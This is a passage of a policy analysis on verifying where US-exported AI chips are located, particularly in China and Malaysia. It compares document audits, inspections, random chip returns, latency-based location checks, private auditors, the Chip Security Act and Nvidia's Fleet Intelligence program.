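Washington may also hesitate to carry out such a threat, because import restrictions would raise costs for American buyers and refusing to license chips for a whole country would reduce Nvidia's sales. BIS made the threat more believable by imposing license requirements on five countries at once, but it kept broad discretion. A government will find it harder to predict when Commerce will decide that it has tolerated evasion than to tell when it has missed a 60-day deadline. Commerce can also overlook evasion more easily than a missed deadline when it needs the country involved.

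The threat is likely to work better in Southeast Asia than in China. Malaysia and Singapore want American chips for their data centers, and allowing a visit would probably be less politically difficult for them than for China. China already faces the strictest chip controls, so the United States has little room to lower China's status further. China can also retaliate against import restrictions by cutting off rare earths.

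Even with Malaysia's full cooperation, an officer might learn only that some chips were missing. If the chips had gone to a data center in mainland China, BIS would still need MOFCOM's permission to look for them there.

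## How much host consent other ways of locating chips need

BIS might still learn something about the chips in a Chinese data center without sending an officer there. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten ways to check AI chip exports, six of which concern where the chips are. They think all ten could be in use within about a year, and they rate each by how far it intrudes on the owner's premises and records. Whether the host government has to agree is a separate question, and in China it is often the harder one because of the country's rules on foreign checks and on sending data abroad.

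### Papers, cameras and returned chips

The least intrusive method is to follow the paperwork. BIS, the exporter or an auditor picks a random sample of chips and traces each one from the factory to the data center. The license, the invoice and the electronic export filing are in the United States, so BIS can read them without help from anyone abroad. The carrier can supply tracking data, but only the buyer has the warehouse and inventory records that show what arrived. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because buyers can forge documents. They think it would mainly confirm that American companies are not selling directly to prohibited customers. The records also end at delivery, so they cannot show where a chip is six months later.

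Video can replace some visits. A data center could install fixed cameras, or an employee could carry a camera through the building while an auditor in another country says where to go and which rack to open. Avellar and Grunewald cite as precedents the sealed cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to watch nuclear material and the cameras that UN inspectors installed at Iraqi missile-engine test stands in the 1990s. Those inspectors worked under an international agreement or a Security Council resolution, and BIS has neither in China. A Chinese company that filmed its server room for BIS without asking MOFCOM would be taking a serious legal risk, even if a video tour does not strictly count as an on-site check.

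Iraq also shows the risk of relying on known sites. The agency's early inspections there concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons program. Similarly, a camera in a licensed data center would not detect smuggled chips in an unlicensed one.

BIS could instead ask owners to send chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office for inspection. It would choose serial numbers at random from a registry, which it would first have to create, and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip. Staff would examine the chip and return it, and BIS could lend a replacement in the meantime. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from another country in time.

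Giving companies two days to hand over chips would work better in Malaysia than in China. If a Malaysian company's chips are in Shenzhen, two days may not be enough to get them back, but a Beijing company that had lent its chips to a military laboratory across town could retrieve one in an afternoon. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) could also forbid companies to hand over chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

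### Timing a reply

The method that seems to need the least from a host government uses the chip itself. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply that only its own key could have produced, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. Since the message has to go out and come back, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

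½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. For a server in Singapore, that rules out China's southern island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A reply within 1 millisecond would put the chip within 100 km, in Singapore, southern Malaysia or the nearby Indonesian islands.

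A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence". Its measurements narrowed one chip's location to 79 km where there were many servers nearby, but another's only to 298 km where the closest usable server was farther off. Each extra millisecond in the round trip adds about 100 km of uncertainty, as *5G CATS* (2026) also calculates.

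Other estimates of the method's precision are similar. CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for a chip-tracking law, puts it at about 50 miles (80 km). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An owner with enough skill and money can defeat the method.

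Locating chips with on-chip software and a network of servers costs very little compared with the chips themselves, even at the highest estimate. Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives the same figures for a network of 100 to 500 servers, or $25,000 per server a year. An earlier paper, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, put the whole cost at under $1 million for several years, presumably with far fewer servers.

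Locating chips precisely in China would depend partly on the Chinese government, because the servers have to be close to the chips. Seoul is about 950 km from Beijing, so a server in Seoul could at best place a Beijing data center within a circle that also includes Shanghai and Osaka. To locate it more precisely, the chip maker would need servers inside China, which the government could refuse.

Precision matters less if the only question is which country a chip is in. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants exported chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to," according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The country is the right thing to check for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, because BIS presumes it will deny licenses for them in China, so one that turns up there is almost certainly there in violation of the rules. Checking the country is of little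 use for the H200s that BIS has licensed for Chinese companies, because those are supposed to be in China and BIS needs to know who is using them. BIS could not tell from a position accurate to within 30 km whether an H200 was in ByteDance's data center or an army institute's, if both were in Beijing.

Chips in storage cannot reply at all. The timing method would therefore have missed the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

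### Who has to agree

| Method | The host government | The owner | The chip maker | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Need not agree for American records; can block records held by the buyer | Supplies delivery and inventory records | Supplies its sales records | No estimate |
| On-site inspection | Admits the inspectors | Opens the site | Nothing | About $2.5 million a year per million chips, if private auditors do it |
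| Remote video | Lets the owner transmit the pictures | Installs cameras or films the site | Nothing | Less than a visit |
| Random returns | Lets the owner hand over chips | Removes chips and sends them in | Nothing | No estimate |
| Timing check | Does not forbid the software or block the signals | Installs the software and keeps the chips connected | Writes the software and runs the servers | Under $1 million, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year |

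Only the US records in the paper trail can be checked without anyone abroad cooperating. An on-site inspection requires the host government to answer a request, approve a date and perhaps send an escort, while the timing check only requires it not to interfere with the company. That is a real advantage for BIS, because a ministry can now block a visit by ignoring a letter but would have to issue an order to stop the signals. MOFCOM has shown that it is willing to issue such orders, as it did in 2007 when it banned unapproved visits.

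### Would China admit a private auditor?

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit private companies, not just government officials, to inspect exported goods. The importer would have to hire one of these companies, either as a condition of its license or in exchange for not needing a license. The auditor could be a large accounting firm, a testing and inspection company such as SGS or Bureau Veritas, or a new company set up for the purpose. BIS would approve the auditor's plan and could penalize the auditor for failing to carry it out.

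Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The program would cost $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 per visit. BIS would need three people for two to five months to set it up, then six to 14 people to run it.

At the same rate, 600,000 H200s in Chinese data centers would need about 500 inspections a year. The most BIS has done in mainland China in a year is a little over 130. Private auditors could solve the staff shortage, but they would still need consent to enter the data centers.

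China may be more willing to admit private auditors than embassy officials. In 1995, McDonnell Douglas employees entered the Nanchang factory when embassy officials could not. A private auditor is not a diplomat, so its visit is less of an affront to sovereignty. The auditor could also be the Chinese branch of an international firm, with Chinese staff. All this reduces C, the harm that the government expects from a visit, in the earlier condition for admitting an inspector (p × L > C).

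But the auditor would be following a plan approved by BIS and would have to report suspected violations to BIS. MOFCOM could reasonably treat the auditor's visit as a foreign government's check, which would require the ministry's consent under the 2024 rules. The arrangement most acceptable to Beijing would also worry Washington, because Chinese employees have to obey Chinese law. MOFCOM might be happy to let them in if it could tell them what to leave out of a report. The buyer also pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to be lenient, although losing its accreditation would be costly.

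MOFCOM would probably accept private auditors more readily than American officers if they were counting servers, but not much more readily if they were reading user records. BIS could test this by making a private audit a condition of some H200 licenses. It already relies on private laboratories to test H200s before they leave the United States.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location checking. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed computer chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to make regulators track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he introduced that May with Republican Bill Huizenga, was milder. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. According to CSIS, the bill would have required location checks within 180 days and required exporters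 to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

A revised bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could choose periodic on-site audits instead of timing checks, and that the bill does not require the audits to be unannounced. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company statements as another option. Commerce could therefore meet the bill's requirement with audits, which work in China only if MOFCOM agrees, or with company statements, which rely on the buyer's word.

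The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not confirm this, but an early version of the timing check has worked on its H100 chips, so the industry's claim that tracking may be impossible is hard to accept. CSIS raised more practical doubts, noting that many data centers sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and that no trusted network of servers yet existed when it was writing in 2025.

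In July 2026 congressional leaders moved to put the act and two other bills on technology exports into the annual defense bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the plan needed from a lawmaker, according to Faisal. As of December 5 the act was not yet law, and Congress was expected to release the text of the defense bill within days.

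### Nvidia's software and the H20 dispute

In December 2025, without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a program that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. The location feature was optional and did not use GPS, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) that the feature relies on server data and communication delays.

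On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the program for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no start date. It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products were still there. The program covered over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement.

Nvidia can require customers who want its chips to use the program without any host government's agreement. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the program if that helped it get approval for sales (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Smugglers have no such incentive, so the program will be most useful for showing that chips that should be in a Malaysian data center have stopped reporting from there.

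Chinese customers would be harder to persuade, because their government objected to location tracking before any law required it. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks." A few weeks earlier, the Trump administration had decided to allow sales of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or be shut down remotely, according to CSIS. Its statement also mentioned the American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, Fortune (2025) reported.

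Nvidia denied the allegation, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The regulator seems to have based its case on what Americans had proposed, not on anything found in an H20.

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a location check does not have to be hidden. Nvidia has published Fleet Intelligence's code, so Chinese engineers can inspect it. According to CAIS Action Fund, the Chip Security Act also may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside an approved area. These are good answers to the charge of secrecy, but a government may still object to Americans knowing where its companies' computers are, and it can tell those companies not to install the software. The regulator summoned Nvidia, not its Chinese customers, which suggests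 that Beijing can also put pressure on the seller. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, Faisal reported.

### A silent chip and an unanswered request

If the software is running and a chip stops replying, the owner may have sold the chip, switched it off, moved it to a network with no outside connection or kept it as a spare. CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal is not reliable evidence of diversion.

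Chips that stop replying for ordinary reasons can easily outnumber those that have been smuggled. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a country's 100,000 chips have been smuggled out and no longer reply, and that 2 percent of the rest are offline on any given day for ordinary reasons. BIS would see about 2,100 silent chips, of which only one in 21 had been smuggled. It could wait to see which ones came back, ask the owners to explain, or demand that they send in a sample. If the answers were poor, it would want to send someone to look. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this kind of sequence, with continuous timing checks and visits reserved for anomalies. The visit would probably go ahead in Malaysia, but in China BIS would again have to ask MOFCOM.

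The signals would be even less informative if Beijing banned the software. Every chip in the country would stop sending them at the same time, and BIS would learn no more about any single owner than it did when the ministry was refusing nearly every visit.

An unanswered request for a visit is just as ambiguous, but under the two-step policy BIS starts the process of listing the company after 60 days, without having to prove that anything is missing. No comparable rule exists for chips that fail to report. Someone would have to decide how long a chip may go without reporting, which excuses count and what the owner loses. BIS could set these terms in its licenses, for example by holding back a buyer's next shipment until the buyer had accounted for any chips in the last one that failed to report. It would not need China's consent for that, but it would have to be willing to delay sales.

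The chip could also enforce the rule itself. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify that license before it could connect. Nobody would have to visit a data center or decide what a missing signal meant, because an unlicensed chip would be of little use. But this comes close to the remote control that Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of building into the H20. Beijing already limits imports of the H200 and could block these chips entirely.
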